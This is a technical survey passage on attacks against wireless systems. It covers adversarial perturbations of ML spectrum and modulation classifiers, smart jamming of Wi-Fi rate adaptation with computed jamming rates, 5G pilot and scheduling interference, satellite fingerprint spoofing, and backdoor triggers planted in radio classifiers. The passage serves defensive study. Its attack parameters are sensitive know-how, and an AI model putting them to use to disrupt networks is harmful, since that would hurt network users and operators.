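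A perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on another with a different channel. An attacker facing several sensors therefore has to design one waveform that works across all their channels. Kim and colleagues did this for two receivers, assuming the attacker knew both networks, their inputs and their channels. Choosing a common direction for the perturbation from the start worked better than designing two perturbations and adding them.

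### Corrupting only the sensing period

Many radios divide time into slots, listen briefly at the start of each one, and transmit for the rest of the slot if the channel seems idle. An attacker can stop them by transmitting only while they listen. Shi, Erpek and colleagues simulated this attack in *Spectrum Data Poisoning with Adversarial Deep Learning* (2019). The transmitter they targeted feeds its last ten power measurements into a neural network, which labels the channel busy or idle.

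The attacker doesn't know this network or its training data. It measures power at its own location and listens for the short acknowledgement that the receiver sends after each successful transmission, which it needs to detect but not decode. It uses 500 of these observations to train its own network to predict whether a transmission will succeed. In a test on another 500 slots, the attacker's network missed 4 of 95 successful transmissions and predicted 8 successes that did not occur. During the attack, the attacker transmits in the sensing period whenever its network predicts success.

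In a run of 500 slots, the attack reduced the number of idle slots the transmitter used from 95 of 96 (98.96%) to 3 (3.13%). The transmitter attempted only 4 transmissions instead of 98, so the attacker had very few left to jam.

The victim's network labelled the channel busy because the attacker's signal made it look busy, not because of a subtle weakness in the network. If that signal weakened with the square of the distance, like the others in the simulation, it arrived with five times the noise power and half the power of the other user's signal. That is 25 times the power that would almost always fool the 1,000-sample energy detector described earlier.

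Learning mainly saved the attacker energy. In the 500 test slots, the attacker's predictions called for 99 transmissions. Transmitting in every sensing period would have blocked the channel at least as well but required five times as many transmissions. Prediction also makes timing harder because it uses the attacker's power measurement from the current slot. The attacker has to measure, run its network and start transmitting before the victim stops listening. Shi and colleagues do not model this delay.

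They call the attack "poisoning", a term that usually refers to corrupting training data. Here the attack falsifies the current inputs to the victim's already trained network but does not change the network itself. Because the network uses the last ten measurements, a false one could affect its decisions for up to nine more slots.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies use stronger attacks and more varied signals. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) tests modulation classifiers against five attacks: the gradient-sign method, PGD, a variant with momentum, a slower search for the smallest successful perturbation, and an attack based on the main direction of variation in the data. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) uses 26 types of modulation and five channel models in a self-protect setting, where a sender tries to mislead an eavesdropper's classifier. New defences were still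 appearing in October 2026, including *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026).

In the examples that Flowers and colleagues examined closely in their earlier work, the network chose a wrong modulation from the right family, such as mistaking 16-QAM for 64-QAM. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025), however, gives an example of a classifier mistaking wideband FM, an analogue signal, for 64-QAM, a digital one. A network can therefore confuse analogue and digital signals, a distinction that a radio might use to recognise an old analogue incumbent.

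The most detailed of these studies is about identifying transmitters. Small manufacturing differences make each transmitter distort its signal slightly differently, and a network can learn to recognise individual devices by this distortion. This hardware fingerprint differs from the channel fingerprint that helper nodes use, which depends on the signal's path. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded signals from 20 transmitters that used LoRa, a slow, long-range radio format for small devices, with the receiver two metres away and a clear line of sight.

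One network identified ten of the devices with 97.6% accuracy. An attacker with full knowledge of the network and each packet could reduce this to 5.2% with a PGD perturbation 30 dB weaker than the signal. It was harder to make the network classify packets as coming from one chosen device. A perturbation of the same strength succeeded for only 21.3% of packets, rising to 71.6% at 25 dB below the signal and 98.9% at 5 dB below. An attacker needs this harder attack to pose as a particular primary user, but can often hide a primary user by causing any misclassification.

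Ma and colleagues then used universal perturbations and removed the attacker's advantages one by one. Perturbations computed on one type of network succeeded against other types at rates from about 49% to 90%. The perturbations worked about as well on recordings from about four months later. Success levelled off at 90% however much power the attacker used, because a strong perturbation made the network assign every packet to the same one of the ten devices, which was correct for a tenth of the packets.

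Timing mattered too. A LoRa packet begins with eight identical, publicly known symbols, which the network uses to identify the device. At the settings tested, each symbol lasts about a millisecond. The simulated attacker used two symbols to synchronise and lost up to another millisecond before transmitting, so it still had most of the eight left. It could make up for the lost time with more power. A faster format would leave much less time to react.

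The final test combined these difficulties. The attacker had different devices, a different type of network and a delayed start, and the victim's recordings came from months later. A perturbation 18 dB weaker than the signal still caused 81.7% of packets to be misidentified in one case, compared with less than 1% for noise of the same strength. (The paper's conclusion gives 80.5%.)

These strengths cannot be converted directly to transmitter power. Ma and colleagues added the perturbation to a processed spectrogram, a picture of how the signal's energy varies over frequency and time. Overlapping radio waves add together, but the resulting spectrogram is generally not the sum of the separate spectrograms. There may therefore be no signal an attacker could send that would produce exactly the required change.

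*A Comprehensive Survey of Wireless Foundation Models for AI-Native 6G Networks* (2026) describes large models that learn from general radio data and then serve many purposes, including sensing, locating devices and managing the network. It warns that corrupted training data could affect all of these uses at once, but does not report such an attack. Khawar's chaff corrupted the training data of a single radio, whereas an attacker who got enough false signals into a shared data set might affect every radio that used the model.

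### From computed numbers to radio waves

The attacks differ greatly in what they require the attacker to know.

| Study | Classifier | Channel to the victim | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khawar | From the primary user's features (connection) to almost nothing (random noise) | Not part of the main simulation | The radio must be learning |
| Sadeghi and Larsson | Everything, or only the training data | Not simulated | Exact, or random with a universal perturbation |
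| Flowers and colleagues | Everything | Direct access, or unknown noise and frequency error | Aligned with the attacker's own signal, but not always with the classifier's block |
| Kim and colleagues | Everything, or a substitute network | Exact, or only its statistics | Exact |
| Shi and colleagues | Nothing; learns from acknowledgements | Not needed | Start of each slot, with no reaction delay |
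| Ma and colleagues | From everything to only the radio format | Not simulated for the perturbation | Exact, unsynchronised, or delayed after synchronising |

The evidence is narrower than one would expect from the number of studies. Sadeghi and Larsson used the same simulated data set and basic network design as Kim and colleagues, and Flowers and colleagues used them in most of their tests. Their matching results show that this kind of network is fragile when it reads 128 samples at a time. They are weaker evidence about sensors that read longer signals, train on local recordings or combine many decisions.

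A real receiver would change the perturbation before it reached the classifier. Flowers and colleagues note that filters remove energy outside the expected band, amplifiers distort waveforms, and converters round samples to fixed steps. The gradient-sign method is especially vulnerable to filtering because its waveform jumps between fixed levels, which spreads energy across a wide range of frequencies. The receiver also adjusts its gain and timing to all the signals it receives, including the attacker's.

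*Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025), which tests networks that infer human activity from Wi-Fi signals, explains why researchers leave gain control and synchronisation out of simulated attacks. These steps do not respond smoothly to small changes in the input, so an attacker cannot compute a useful gradient through them. The paper therefore adds perturbations after this processing and limits them to shapes that resemble real interference. It describes the result as a strict upper bound on the disruption an attacker could cause.

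That description fits the best possible digital attack, but not the measured success of a particular algorithm. Someone who can change the classifier's input directly can do anything a radio attacker can, and more, but PGD may miss a stronger perturbation. A radio attacker could also exploit steps that the simulation omits, for example by disrupting the receiver's synchronisation. A network that survives a digital test may therefore still fail against a real transmitter.

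Most of these studies also measure only whether the classifier's label is wrong. Shi and colleagues are the exception, because they simulate the decision to transmit and count the slots the radio loses. The effect of the modulation and identification attacks on spectrum sharing depends on what the radio does with a wrong label. For example, a radio that averaged the labels of a hundred blocks would defeat an attack that works only when perfectly aligned with a block, but not a universal perturbation that works on most blocks.

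## Attacks on estimates of link quality

Once a radio has a channel, it chooses how fast to transmit based on an estimate of link quality. An attacker can distort that estimate with much less interference than it would take to block the link.

### How a radio chooses its data rate

802.11g Wi-Fi devices can send at twelve rates, from 1 to 54 megabits per second (Mbps). Some radios choose a rate based on the measured signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). For example, a device might require 25 dB for 54 Mbps and 6 dB for 6 Mbps, and pick the fastest rate that the latest measurement allows. Many others count lost packets instead. The receiver acknowledges every packet that arrives intact, so the sender treats a missing acknowledgement as a loss.

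Automatic Rate Fallback (ARF), the earliest documented algorithm of this kind, tries the next faster rate after ten successes in a row. If the first packet at the new rate fails, ARF goes straight back. At any other time, it drops to the next slower rate after two consecutive losses.

Lowering the data rate makes sense if a weak signal caused the losses, because slower rates tolerate more noise. It does little against short bursts of strong interference, and a slower packet is also more likely to be hit by a burst because it spends longer in the air. Both causes leave the sender without an acknowledgement, so it can't tell them apart.

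An attacker who destroys only ARF's trial packets, one in every eleven, therefore keeps the link at 1 Mbps. The other ten packets arrive slowly, and the link delivers about 0.9 Mbps. Nearly all the damage comes from ARF's response to the losses, since a link fixed at 54 Mbps that lost the same share of its packets would still deliver about 49 Mbps.

### Holding a link at its lowest rate

*On the Robustness of IEEE802.11 Rate Adaptation Algorithms against Smart Jamming* (Noubir, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2011) studied four algorithms. Three came from MadWifi, an open-source Wi-Fi driver, and the fourth from a Windows driver whose workings were not public.

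AMRR, one of the MadWifi algorithms, follows much the same rules as ARF. ONOE checks its results once a second, adding a credit if more than 90% of packets succeeded and subtracting one otherwise. It raises the rate when it has ten credits. SampleRate estimates how long a packet takes at each rate, including retries, and uses the rate with the shortest time. After every ten packets, it tries a different rate to keep its estimates current.

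The attack first forces the rate down and then holds it there. The researchers calculated that about 10% of packets must be lost to hold the rate down with AMRR or SampleRate, and 5% with ONOE. In their experiments, a jammer kept the link at 1 Mbps by destroying eight packets a second with SampleRate, six with AMRR and five with ONOE. The jammer could not keep the Windows driver at 1 Mbps, because the driver tried 2 Mbps again after every success, however often those attempts failed.

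The jammer could choose its targets because every Wi-Fi packet starts with an unencrypted header that gives its rate. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much this helped. According to its abstract, a jammer that ignores the header needs 100 times as much energy to have the same effect on SampleRate, but according to its discussion of the results, it needs only twice as much. The larger figure probably refers to keeping the rate low and the smaller one to lowering it in the first place.

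The researchers connected the radios with cables in these tests, which made the results repeatable. The jammer took about 2 milliseconds to react, too long to hit fast Wi-Fi packets, so the researchers narrowed the channel from 20 to 5 MHz to make each packet last four times as long. The experiment is good evidence of how the algorithms respond to losses, but weaker evidence that the same equipment could have attacked an ordinary network.

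One slow link also slows the others on its channel. Wi-Fi gives stations equal chances to send a packet, whatever their rates. If two links take turns, one at 54 Mbps and the other at 1 Mbps, the slow packets occupy the channel 54 times as long, and each link gets just under 1 Mbps. When Noubir and colleagues attacked only one of several links in a test, its throughput fell from 16.1 to 1.02 Mbps. The average on the others fell from 15.4 to 0.96 Mbps, although they were still sending at 54 Mbps.

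With ONOE, the slowdown can outlast the attack because slow packets keep the channel busy, busy stations collide more often, and ONOE counts collisions as losses. Noubir and colleagues calculated that when three or more stations are constantly sending, collisions alone would almost always stop ONOE from earning enough credits to speed up again.

### The rate of jamming

Orakcal and Starobinski (2014), in *Jamming-Resistant Rate Adaptation in Wi-Fi Networks*, turned this weakness into a number. Their attacker destroys a burst of a packets out of every T that the victim sends, and the rate of jamming is

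RoJ = a / T

For each algorithm, they looked for the smallest value that keeps throughput at or below the slowest rate, which for 802.11g means a throughput loss of about 98%. A lower value means the algorithm is more vulnerable. This attacker repeats a fixed pattern and never reads a packet's header, so it can be simpler than the jammer of Noubir and colleagues, but it has to know which algorithm the victim uses.

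For ARF, an attacker who destroys every trial packet destroys 1/(10 + 1) of all packets, or 9.1%. Orakcal and Starobinski also proved that the minimum is at least 1/12, or 8.3%, because an attacker who lets a packet through at 2 Mbps or more must destroy at least one extra packet to bring the average back down.

SampleRate has a different weak point. It stops using any rate that fails four times in a row and does not try it again for ten seconds. Ruling out all eleven faster rates takes 4 × 11 = 44 losses. The radio then sends at 1 Mbps for ten seconds, which is time for 1,000 packets of 10,000 bits, before the attacker has to repeat the burst:

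RoJ = 44 / (44 + 1,000) ≈ 4.2%

In simulation the figure was 4.7%, because acknowledgements took up time and the radio sent only 890 packets in the ten seconds. The result depends heavily on how long SampleRate excludes a failed rate. Noubir and colleagues describe a version that excludes it for only two seconds. Against that version, by the same formula, this attack would need 18%, more than the 10% their own method requires.

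Orakcal and Starobinski's remedy, Randomised ARF, moves to the next faster rate with probability one in ten after each success. It waits as long as ARF on average, but the attacker can no longer predict which packet will be the first at the new rate. It also falls back only after two consecutive losses.

| Algorithm | Proved | Simulated minimum |
|---|---|---|
| ARF | 9.1% is enough | 9.1% |
| SampleRate | 4.2% is enough | 4.7% |
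| Randomised ARF | At least 19.5% is necessary | 33.3% |

The often-quoted 33% for the randomised algorithm comes from simulation. The proven guarantee is 19.5%, for a radio with only two rates, where the simulated minimum was 22.2%. Having twelve rates helps the victim, because a burst that pushes it down one step may leave it well above the slowest rate.

The randomised version averaged 49 Mbps against the attack pattern that held ARF at 0.91 Mbps. Without an attacker, both versions averaged about 54 Mbps on a perfect channel, and the randomised version did slightly better on a lossy one. Orakcal and Starobinski ran no tests on real radios.

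The guarantee covers only attackers who can't see the current rate. An attacker who reads the header in time could wait for the rate to change and then destroy two packets. With an average of ten successes between changes, the attacker would destroy 2 packets in 12, or about 17%. This is still nearly twice the figure for ARF, but the improvement comes from requiring a second loss, not from the randomness. Noubir and colleagues suggest both randomising the trials and encrypting the header, but tested neither.

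### Fixed rates in an office building

If rate adaptation causes so much of the damage, a radio might perform better without it. Pelechrinis, Broustis and colleagues (2011) tested this over the air in *A Measurement-Driven Anti-Jamming System for 802.11 Networks*, using 37 Wi-Fi nodes on one floor of a university building. They measured 80 links, each facing a jammer that alternated between transmitting and sleeping for random periods and did not target the rate algorithm.

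While the jammer was transmitting, throughput fell almost to zero with both fixed and adaptive rates. When the jammer paused, a fixed-rate link resumed at full speed, but links using the rate-adaptation algorithms SampleRate, AMRR and ONOE sped up only gradually. SampleRate and ONOE often took more than ten seconds to recover, by which time the jammer might be transmitting again.

Fixed rates performed better than rate adaptation on good links, and the advantage grew when the jammer was idle for less time. Adaptation performed better on poor links, because the fixed rate was too fast for them even without interference. For an application that needed 54 Mbps, SampleRate did better than the fixed rate only on links that delivered a very small share of their packets.

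As a compromise, Pelechrinis and colleagues had the radio store the last rate that worked while the jammer was idle and return to it at the start of the next idle period. Every few cycles, the radio searched all the rates again in case the link had changed. On one network, this raised throughput by up to 100% compared with the radio's own algorithm. It also raised a neighbouring access point's throughput by up to 23%, because the jammed access point spent less time sending slow packets.

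The remedy depends on a separate system to detect when jamming starts and stops. An attacker who destroys only a few packets a second would be harder to detect than one who transmits for seconds at a time.

### Teaching a radio to avoid a safer setting

A data rate is only one of the settings a cognitive radio controls. Clancy and Goergen describe how an attacker could use throughput, which interference can change, to influence a choice about security, which it can't. Their learning radio scores each combination of settings with an objective function:

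f = w₁P + w₂R + w₃S

Here the weights apply to scores for low power use (P), high throughput (R) and security (S). Suppose the radio can choose between a weaker security level s₁ and a stronger level s₂, with a normal throughput of r₂ at either. Whenever it tries the stronger level, the attacker interferes and lowers the throughput to r₁. The radio then prefers the weaker level if

r₁ < r₂ − (w₃/w₂)(s₂ − s₁)

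Suppose the throughput weight is 1, the security weight is 0.5, the security gain is 4 and normal throughput is 10. Without interference, the stronger level scores 2 points more than the weaker one. To reverse this, the attacker must push throughput at the stronger level below 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8, so a cut of just over a fifth is enough. At 7, for example, the stronger level scores 7 + 2 = 9 and the weaker one scores 10, so the radio chooses the weaker level even though it calculates both scores correctly.

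With a security weight of 2.5 or more, even a complete loss of throughput would not make the weaker level score higher. A designer could also make strong security a fixed requirement rather than trading it against speed. The attacker could then still block the link but could not make the radio drop encryption. Clancy and Goergen point out that the same attack can work on people, since an engineer whose link fails every time encryption is on may eventually turn it off.

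The radio keeps using the weaker level after the interference stops because it chooses levels by their past results. Once the weaker level has the better record, the radio has no reason to try the stronger one, so it collects no evidence that the interference has ended. Clancy and Goergen recommend that radios keep re-evaluating what they have learned, for instance with a moving average that gradually discards old results.

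How fast the radio recovers depends on how often it experiments. Suppose it has recorded a throughput of 6 for the stronger level, and each new trial moves the record a tenth of the way towards the latest measurement. The record passes 8 on the seventh trial after the attack stops. A radio that tries the stronger level once an hour therefore recovers in seven hours, while one that never tries it does not recover. SampleRate's ten-second exclusion is a simple version of such an expiry rule, and it forces the attacker to keep repeating the burst.

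The attack fails against an offline learner because the attacker can corrupt only the learner's single measurement of its surroundings. This lowers the predicted throughput of both levels equally, so the stronger one still leads by 2 points. The drawback is that the radio can't learn from how its settings actually perform.

### Link adaptation in 5G

In a 5G network, the phone measures known reference signals, called pilots, and reports the channel's quality and its rank, the number of separate data streams it can carry between several antennas. The base station uses these reports to choose the modulation and error-correcting code.

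Outsiders can read much of this exchange. Bertino (2026) notes that mobile network designers have strengthened security in the upper layers, while the physical layer and the layer that schedules access to it remain in plaintext. Dino (2025), in *From Passive Sniffing to Active Signal Injection*, found that cheap, open-source tools could observe and manipulate 5G's physical-layer signals.

Ashik and Hossain (2026), in *DoSQ*, used 5G's unencrypted scheduling messages, which specify when and how the base station will send data to each phone. These messages are the counterpart of Wi-Fi's readable rate header. On a private test network, interfering with one phone's data cut the useful data rate of a YouTube live stream by up to 50% and left a second phone in the same cell largely unaffected. A classifier also estimated from the scheduling messages alone whether the stream was doing badly. In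 the 1% of cases where it was most confident, it was right 87% of the time, about four times the base rate. An attacker could use such estimates to interfere no more than necessary.

*An Open-RAN Testbed for Detecting and Mitigating Radio-Access Anomalies* (2025) reports that 5G's standard link adaptation can be too slow to follow a jammer that switches on and off quickly, so links fail. It proposes holding the phone at the slowest setting observed during the jamming. This is the opposite of what Pelechrinis and colleagues recommend, because the paper aims to deliver urgent messages on time rather than to maximise throughput. The slow setting also uses more of the cell's capacity per phone, which would help an attacker who only wants to slow the network down.

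Targeted attacks may not be the main danger in practice. *On the Resilience of 5G NR Against Jamming* (2026) considers plain, continuous noise far more likely, because selective interference takes substantial effort, synchronisation and knowledge of the system.

Packet loss can also affect software above the radio layer. TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, treats lost packets as a sign of congestion and slows down. In *Stealthy Off-Target Coupled-Control-Plane Jamming*, Gupta, Yeh and Knightly emulated interference with the short frames that Wi-Fi 6 uses to measure the channel before sending data. One interference pattern reduced traffic without congestion control to roughly half its normal level and TCP traffic to 14%. Another, designed to trigger TCP's response to severe congestion, reduced TCP traffic to about 1% while jamming for less than 0.1% of the time. The emulator assumed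 that every attempt at interference succeeded, so these are worst-case figures.

### True messages about a false channel

Attackers can falsify feedback or the measurement behind it, and authentication helps only against false feedback. *Security Analysis of 5G NR Device-to-Device Sidelink Communications* (2025) examines direct links between 5G devices, whose acknowledgements are not authenticated. A false acknowledgement makes the sender treat a lost block as delivered, and a false report of failure makes it resend a block needlessly. The forged reply must arrive at exactly the right time and have a stronger signal than the genuine one. A message authentication code would let the sender reject the forgery.

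*WHACK* (Meneghello et al., 2024) presents a prototype attack that uses false channel reports to disrupt beamforming, in which an access point combines several antennas to aim its signal at each receiver. As with spectrum sensors, authentication would not stop a legitimate participant from sending false reports.

An attacker can distort estimates of link quality by corrupting the pilots, without forging anything. *On singularity attacks in MIMO channels* (Sodagari and Clancy, 2013) proposed jamming pilots to lower the rank that a receiver estimates. *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer attack that uses selective interference to alter 5G quality and rank reports. It also presents simulations in which a false measurement is traced to the base station.

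The simulated phone estimates the channel from the pilots, and a neural network compresses the estimate into 208 bits. The base station's network expands them again and uses the result to aim its 32 antennas. Zhai and colleagues assume that every bit arrives correctly. The attacker, who also has 32 antennas, transmits only during the pilots, so the phone receives

y = B·h + v + w

where h is the true channel, B represents the known pilots, v is the attacker's signal as it arrives and w is noise. The phone's estimator is linear, so it adds K·v to the estimate, where K is the matrix it uses to turn received samples into a channel estimate. A tag on the 208 bits would be valid, because the phone really did compute them.

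The attacker knew the neural networks and the pilots but only the statistics of the channel to the phone. With a strong direct path to the phone and 4 dB less transmitted energy than the pilots, the attacker reduced the achievable data rate from 3.29 to 2.43 bits per second per hertz. Random noise with the same transmitted energy reduced it only to 3.28. Without a direct path, the rate stayed at 3.22, but it fell to 2.32 when the attacker knew the channel exactly.

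The attack that most distorted the phone's own estimate did less harm than another attack. It left a rate of 2.66 because the networks removed some of its effect. A phone that checked only the size of its estimation error could therefore underrate the more damaging attack.

Training the networks on corrupted pilots helped a little. Against an attacker who adapted to the new networks, the rate rose from 2.43 to 2.59, which recovered less than a fifth of the loss. Against a stronger attack that had as much energy as the pilots, the rate rose from 1.68 to 2.25.

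Cryptography can do more if it protects the pilots themselves. *Active Eavesdropper Mitigation via Orthogonal Channel Estimation* (Marti and Studer, 2023) proposes secret pilots against an eavesdropper who interferes with channel measurement to make the transmitter aim its beam at the eavesdropper. Like Liu and Ning's keyed training sequences, secret pilots keep an attacker from preparing a matching signal in advance. But noise can still spoil the measurement, and a phone can use secret pilots only if its base station has shared the secret with it.

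## Experiments with real transmitters

The attacker's hardware, the radio path and the victim's receiver all change a computed perturbation before it reaches the victim's neural network. In a 2023 experiment, an over-the-air attack designed to allow for these changes did about twice as much damage as ordinary noise. Several newer studies report much stronger effects, but their attacks travelled through a cable, existed only in software or altered data after the radio had measured it.

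### Four obstacles

An attacker has to deal with an unknown channel, a timing offset, a frequency offset and limited knowledge of the victim's network. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, put the first three into one formula. (This is Zikun Liu, not the Yao Liu who designed the helper nodes.) Wi-Fi and mobile networks divide their band into many narrow subcarriers. If the attacker sends the value v_i on subcarrier i, the receiver gets

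r_i = v_i · e^(jφ) · e^(−j2π·f_i·Δt) · h_i + g_i

where h_i is the attacker's channel, Δt the timing offset, f_i the subcarrier's frequency, φ a phase shift caused by the frequency offset, and g_i noise.

The channel changes the strength and phase of each subcarrier differently, so the perturbation that arrives has a different shape from the one sent. The attacker can't measure this channel directly, because only the victim receives the altered signal.

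The timing offset arises because the attacker doesn't know exactly when the genuine transmission will start. Even a 50-nanosecond delay makes the phase error of a 20 MHz-wide perturbation vary by a full turn across its band.

The frequency offset arises because no two oscillators run at exactly the same rate. At 5 GHz, a difference of one part in five million rotates the phase of the attacker's signal by a full circle relative to the genuine signal every millisecond. The attacker therefore has to treat the phase on arrival as random. In the earlier example of a linear classifier, a phase error of 12° was enough to defeat the attack.

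The formula leaves out the victim's network, the processing before it and the genuine signal that the perturbation will combine with. An attacker can partly compensate for not knowing these by using a substitute network and a universal perturbation, but the attack then does less damage.

### A perturbation sent through the air

Liu and colleagues built an attack called RAFA and tested it on FIRE, a neural network that helps a base station aim its antennas. FIRE predicts the channel to each phone from the channel in the other direction, so phones don't have to use up capacity sending channel reports. The base station measures the channel from the phone when the phone transmits a publicly known sequence. RAFA transmits during that measurement, so the base station measures a mixture of the two signals.

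The researchers trained their own version of FIRE and ran the attack in a 10-by-7-metre laboratory. The base station had four antennas, the attacker had one, and the client device moved between 16 positions. The attacker knew the network and had data similar to the network's training data. It did not synchronise with either device, so it repeated a perturbation designed to tolerate random timing and phase. It estimated its own channel by listening to the base station's broadcasts, since a radio path is normally the same in both directions.

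Without an attack, the predicted channel had an SNR of 17.8 dB. RAFA lowered this by about 4.1 dB on average, while random noise under the same strength limit lowered it by about 2 dB. The attacking signal reached the base station with less than 5% of the client's power (about 13 dB weaker). The researchers calculated that the attack cut the achievable data rate by 27%, compared with 13% for noise. An ordinary universal perturbation, designed without allowing for the radio path, cut it by 14%, so it had lost almost all its advantage over noise by the time it arrived.

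When the researchers ignored the attacker's channel, RAFA lost about 60% of its effect on FIRE. Ignoring the timing and frequency offsets reduced the effect by only 7.5%, probably because FIRE corrects such offsets before making its prediction. In a simulation, an attacker who knew each input exactly lowered the SNR by 11.0 dB, while RAFA, which works without knowing the input, lowered it by 7.8 dB with the same limit on strength.

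The attack on a second system, DLoc, was a simulation based on recorded channels. DLoc locates a device using 16 antennas across four access points. RAFA raised its median error from 1.04 to about 1.75 metres, but needed roughly half the power of the user's own signal. The timing and frequency offsets mattered most, and ignoring them removed 73% of the attack's effect. One transmitter has little control over what arrives at four separate places, which again favours defenders with several sensors.

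RAFA took 13 seconds on average to compute a perturbation for FIRE. In the experiment, neither the attacker nor the base station moved. If the path between them changed within those 13 seconds, the attacker would be correcting for an outdated channel.

FIRE outputs a channel and DLoc a position, so neither target was a signal classifier. The FIRE experiment is good evidence that a computed perturbation can still work after transmission over a real radio path. It is weaker evidence about attacks on a sensor that decides whether a radar is present, because such a sensor may average over many more samples or make a simpler decision. Later work covers more kinds of target. *Magmaw* (2025), for example, proposes universal perturbations for links in which machine learning merges the processing steps of transmitter and receiver, whatever kind of data the links carry.

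### Satellite fingerprints

Hardware fingerprinting can substitute for cryptographic keys on old satellites that lack them, because a ground station can use it without changing the satellite. But *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) observes that researchers have mostly tried to make fingerprints reliable across times and places, and have often overlooked their security.

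In *SATversary*, Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2025) attacked SATIQ, a system that recognises transmitters on the 66 satellites of the Iridium communications network. SATIQ turns the start of each message into a fingerprint, compares it with a stored example from the same transmitter, and accepts the message if the two are close enough.

The paper describes its evaluation as "in the real world", which is true of the target, an existing system called SATIQ, and of the satellite signals, 1.7 million messages recorded over 40 days. However, the researchers sent none of the attacks over the air. For jamming and spoofing, they connected two real radios by cable and, in some tests, a channel emulator, which imitates the fading and reflections of a radio path. This let them control the conditions and avoid breaking broadcasting rules. They tested the jamming offline, against the recorded messages.

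The jamming attack uses one prepared signal that shifts the fingerprints of many messages. Smailes and colleagues set SATIQ to accept 95% of genuine messages. A jamming signal 30 to 40 dB weaker than the satellite's then made it reject half of them. Earlier work had found that random noise had the same effect at 2.7 dB below the satellite's signal, so the prepared signal needed roughly 500 to 5,000 times less power. It worked at any phase, and the channel model made little difference. But the attacker knew the fingerprinting network completely and could transmit at the same time as the start of each message.

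These rejections block genuine messages but don't cause forged ones to be accepted. They could still cause harm in a shared band, because a radio that used fingerprints to recognise a satellite might reject the real satellite's signal as forged and transmit over it. The same could happen if interference corrupted an authentication tag.

Spoofing is harder because the attacker's radio leaves its own fingerprint on every message it replays. Smailes and colleagues trained a neural network to distort each message in advance to remove this fingerprint. They measured success by SATIQ's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where it accepts false messages as often as it rejects genuine ones. Random guessing would give an equal error rate of 50%.

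| Path between the two radios | Plain replay | Replay with the fingerprint reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Cable only | 39.1% | 41.9% |
| Emulated rural path with a clear line of sight | 26.4% | 39.8% |
| Emulated city path without a line of sight | 26.4% | 26.5% |

The correction worked well on the clear path but failed in the emulated city, where reflections changed the signal more than the fingerprint did. Swapping in other radios of the same kind made it only slightly less effective, so an attacker might not have to retrain it for each device. Much more expensive signal generators had already reproduced fingerprints perfectly in a laboratory.

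In a third attack, run in software, a sequence of messages gradually replaced the stored example. Each message was close enough to the last for SATIQ to accept it, but different enough to trigger an update. By the end, the system accepted the attacker's transmitter. If an attacker did this by radio, it would be a belief manipulation attack, because the false example would remain after the transmissions stopped. Smailes and colleagues assume that the attacker can insert the messages, and leave open whether affordable radios could send them accurately enough. Making the system accept both the legitimate transmitter and the attacker's was harder, and failed when the acceptance threshold was strict.

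### Backdoors that begin in a transmitter

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a network during training. The attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training signals and gives them all the same false label. The network learns to associate the trigger with that label but still classifies ordinary signals correctly, so tests on clean data do not reveal the backdoor. Later, the attacker adds the trigger to a signal to make the network give it the false label.

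Most earlier backdoors for radio classifiers required an attacker to edit a finished data set. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) proposes creating the trigger in a transmitter's power amplifier instead. An amplifier clips any part of a signal that exceeds its limit. The attacker slightly raises the amplitude of samples already near the limit, and the extra clipping leaves a distortion that serves as the trigger.

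The researchers simulated the transmitter, amplifier, fading channel and receiver, so "physical" describes only the attack's design. The target was VT-CNN2, the small network that Sadeghi and Larsson attacked in 2018. At an SNR of 8 dB, poisoning 5% of the training symbols produced the chosen label about 95% of the time. Two earlier attacks that edited the data set needed to poison 12% and 15% to do as well.

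The attack may be harder in practice than in the simulation because the attacker has to change the labels as well as the signals, and a radio transmission cannot change labels. A defender who labels the recordings independently, or protects the label file from tampering, could therefore block the attack even if the distorted signals got into the data set.

The trigger must also reach the victim later, from a separate transmitter, but the simulation adds it directly to the received test signal. Salmi and Bogucka justify this by citing an earlier finding that fading does not affect triggers, but that finding was about a different kind of trigger. In the test of RAFA on FIRE, the attacker's channel was the most important obstacle.

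The same researchers take another approach in *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (2026). The attacker finds the part of the signal that most influences the classification and puts the trigger there. The attacker needs the training data but no knowledge of the network. This attack was also tested in simulation, where it succeeded against one type of network 69% of the time at an SNR of −16 dB and 80% of the time at 16 dB.

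The paper does not report how often the classifier chose the target label at −16 dB without a trigger, so the trigger's contribution to that result is unclear. The trigger was at least 15 dB weaker than the signal, and therefore at least 31 dB weaker than the noise. A classifier that can barely detect the signal may often choose the target label even without a trigger.

### An Open RAN testbed

Open RAN is a design for mobile networks in which equipment and software from different companies work together. Its controllers run applications called xApps, which make decisions within 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and rApps, which make slower decisions. Many of these applications read from a common store called the shared data layer.

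In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) attacked an xApp that detects interference with a phone's transmissions. The base station adapts the data rate to the conditions when the xApp detects interference, and otherwise keeps the rate fixed. One version of the xApp classifies spectrograms, and another uses performance counters, including the data rate and the share of failed blocks.

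The network, the phone's signals and the interference were all real, and the radios communicated over the air. A malicious application added the perturbation in software, not by radio, by changing the spectrogram or counters in the shared data layer before the classifier read them. The attacker knew nothing about the classifier's design, but could see its inputs and outputs and used them to train a copy.

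Timing affected this attack too. Computing a new perturbation for each spectrogram took 4 seconds with the most accurate copy, so the attacker would miss 87.5% of the spectrograms. A universal perturbation avoids this delay. At the greatest strength tested, it reduced the classifier's accuracy to 37%, worse than random guessing between the two labels. At 40% of that strength, accuracy was still 89%.

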